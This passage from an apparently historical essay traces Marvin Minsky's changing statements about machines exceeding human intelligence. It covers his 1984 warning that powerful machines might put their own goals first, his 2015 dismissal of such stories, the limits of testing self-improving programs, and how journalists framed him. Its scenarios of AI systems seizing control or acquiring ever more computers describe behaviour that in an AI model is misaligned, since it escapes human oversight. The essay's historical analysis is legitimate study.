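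In May 2014, when he was 86, Minsky told the *Jerusalem Post* he expected that "some computers will become more intelligent than most people" (Elis, *For artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, computers have soul*). He reasoned that a nerve fibre carries at most about 1,000 impulses a second, while the parts of a computer perform many millions of operations in that time and are far from their limit. He would not predict "even roughly" when the large changes would come, though he thought there would be several in the next generation or two.

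Elis asked whether a computer could have a soul. "Why not?" said Minsky. By a soul he meant a person's idea of what they are and where they came from. He thought computers left to themselves would form such ideas too, and that if they came across a book on computer science they would laugh and say it couldn't be right. When Elis asked whether this would be good or bad, Minsky talked instead about people who dislike having a limited lifespan, who might recode their brains, jump into a computer, and live 1,000 years instead of 100. With Horgan in 1993, he had also turned from the machines' point of view to the prospect of people becoming machines.

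Minsky urged people to think "more seriously" about the next hundred years, saying this would improve the chances of a good outcome. He then added, "I don't know what good is, but it's nice to have such a word." He was joking in the second remark but not the first, so a reporter who printed only one would have misled readers about how serious he was.

He sounded much less worried a year later. The Washington Post's *Marvin Minsky, an architect of artificial intelligence, dies at 88* (2016) quotes a 2015 interview in which someone asked him whether machines would become smarter than people and whether that would be good. He answered that they would "certainly become faster". There were many stories of how things could go bad, he said, but "I don't see any way of taking them seriously", because he could hardly see why anybody would install such machines on a large scale "without a lot of testing".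 The phrase "hard to take seriously", now sometimes attributed to him, is a fair paraphrase but not his wording.

Testing is a sensible answer to some of the dangers Minsky had described. A trial run might have exposed the Mailman in *True Names*, much as Brian finds his mistake with Robin. But testing does little about the danger in *Life*, because people can come to depend on a computer that has passed every test. A self-improving program raises another problem, because the version people tested will not be the version they end up with.

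Minsky had also given reasons why people might skip the tests. *Life* reported that he cited the race with the Russians, and in 1984 he blamed greed and laziness. His 2015 answer depends on the people in charge being patient and careful, which he had doubted before.

### A steady belief or a change of mind

People who knew Minsky tended to describe his conviction as lifelong. Levy (2016), in *Marvin Minsky’s Marvelous Meat Machine*, writes that he believed as early as the 1950s that computers would have human-like cognition. Winston (2016), in *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)*, recalls that he championed the idea that computers would one day think like people "and surpass us", and had no patience with doubters. Both wrote just after his death, when people tend to simplify a life story, and Winston had been his student. But the texts support their accounts, because Minsky's claim that machines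 would exceed people changed little from 1961 to 2014 apart from the dates.

On this reading, Minsky held the same beliefs all along and only shifted the emphasis. This reading is weakest on control, where his view itself changed. In 1984 he thought the slightest accident could lead powerful machines to put their goals first, but in 2015 he could not take such stories seriously.

The 2015 answer is therefore the best evidence that he changed his mind. In the afterword he had used *With Folded Hands* and *Colossus* to explain a danger he considered real, and he later dismissed this kind of story. But he never publicly withdrew the earlier warnings or explained what had changed. The obituary gives only a short extract from his answer, so it isn't clear which stories he had in mind.

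Even if Minsky did change his mind about the danger, that cannot explain the contrast between "pets" and "our children". Around 1990 he was still talking about machines that want ever more computers, and he dismissed the danger 21 years after the 1994 essay, when both lines had long been in print.

### The provocateur and the press

Minsky liked to startle people. MIT News repeats a description from *The Washington Post* of a man who could anticipate what others were thinking and then "conjure up an even more intriguing variation". At Bell Labs in 1952, he proposed a machine whose only function was to switch itself off whenever someone switched it on, and Claude Shannon built one. Someone with this sense of humour could easily have made the remark about pets to amuse or alarm a reporter.

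Minsky kept arguing for these views in print, though, which is hard to explain if the remarks were only provocation. He described how the computers of 1966 could improve themselves, wrote a book to explain how mindless parts could think, and calculated how many bits a replacement brain would need to hold. Horgan detected no irony in the "racist" remark. Minsky could enjoy shocking people with something he believed, so his taste for provocation better explains his wording, such as "meat" and "dressed up chimpanzees", than his opinions.

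Journalists and editors also shaped his reputation, and someone who read only their headings could take him for an alarmist or an optimist, depending on the year. Darrach's article is the only source for the forecast of a human-level machine within eight years and for the mention of pets. *Life*'s table of contents (1970) listed the article as "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", the title Muehlhauser used, and advertised "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". *Scientific American* used a more hopeful subtitle in 1994, about longer life and greater wisdom, but put "veiled warning" in the headline when it reprinted part of the 1966 essay.

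Misreporting by journalists explains the pets line better than it explains Minsky's other statements. He wrote "ultimate risk" and "they will be our children" himself, and these are the strongest expressions of his fear and his hope. Interviewers after Darrach also reported him sounding much as he does in his essays. If journalists had invented his views on machines succeeding humans, his published work would be tamer than their quotations, but on most points it is at least as bold.
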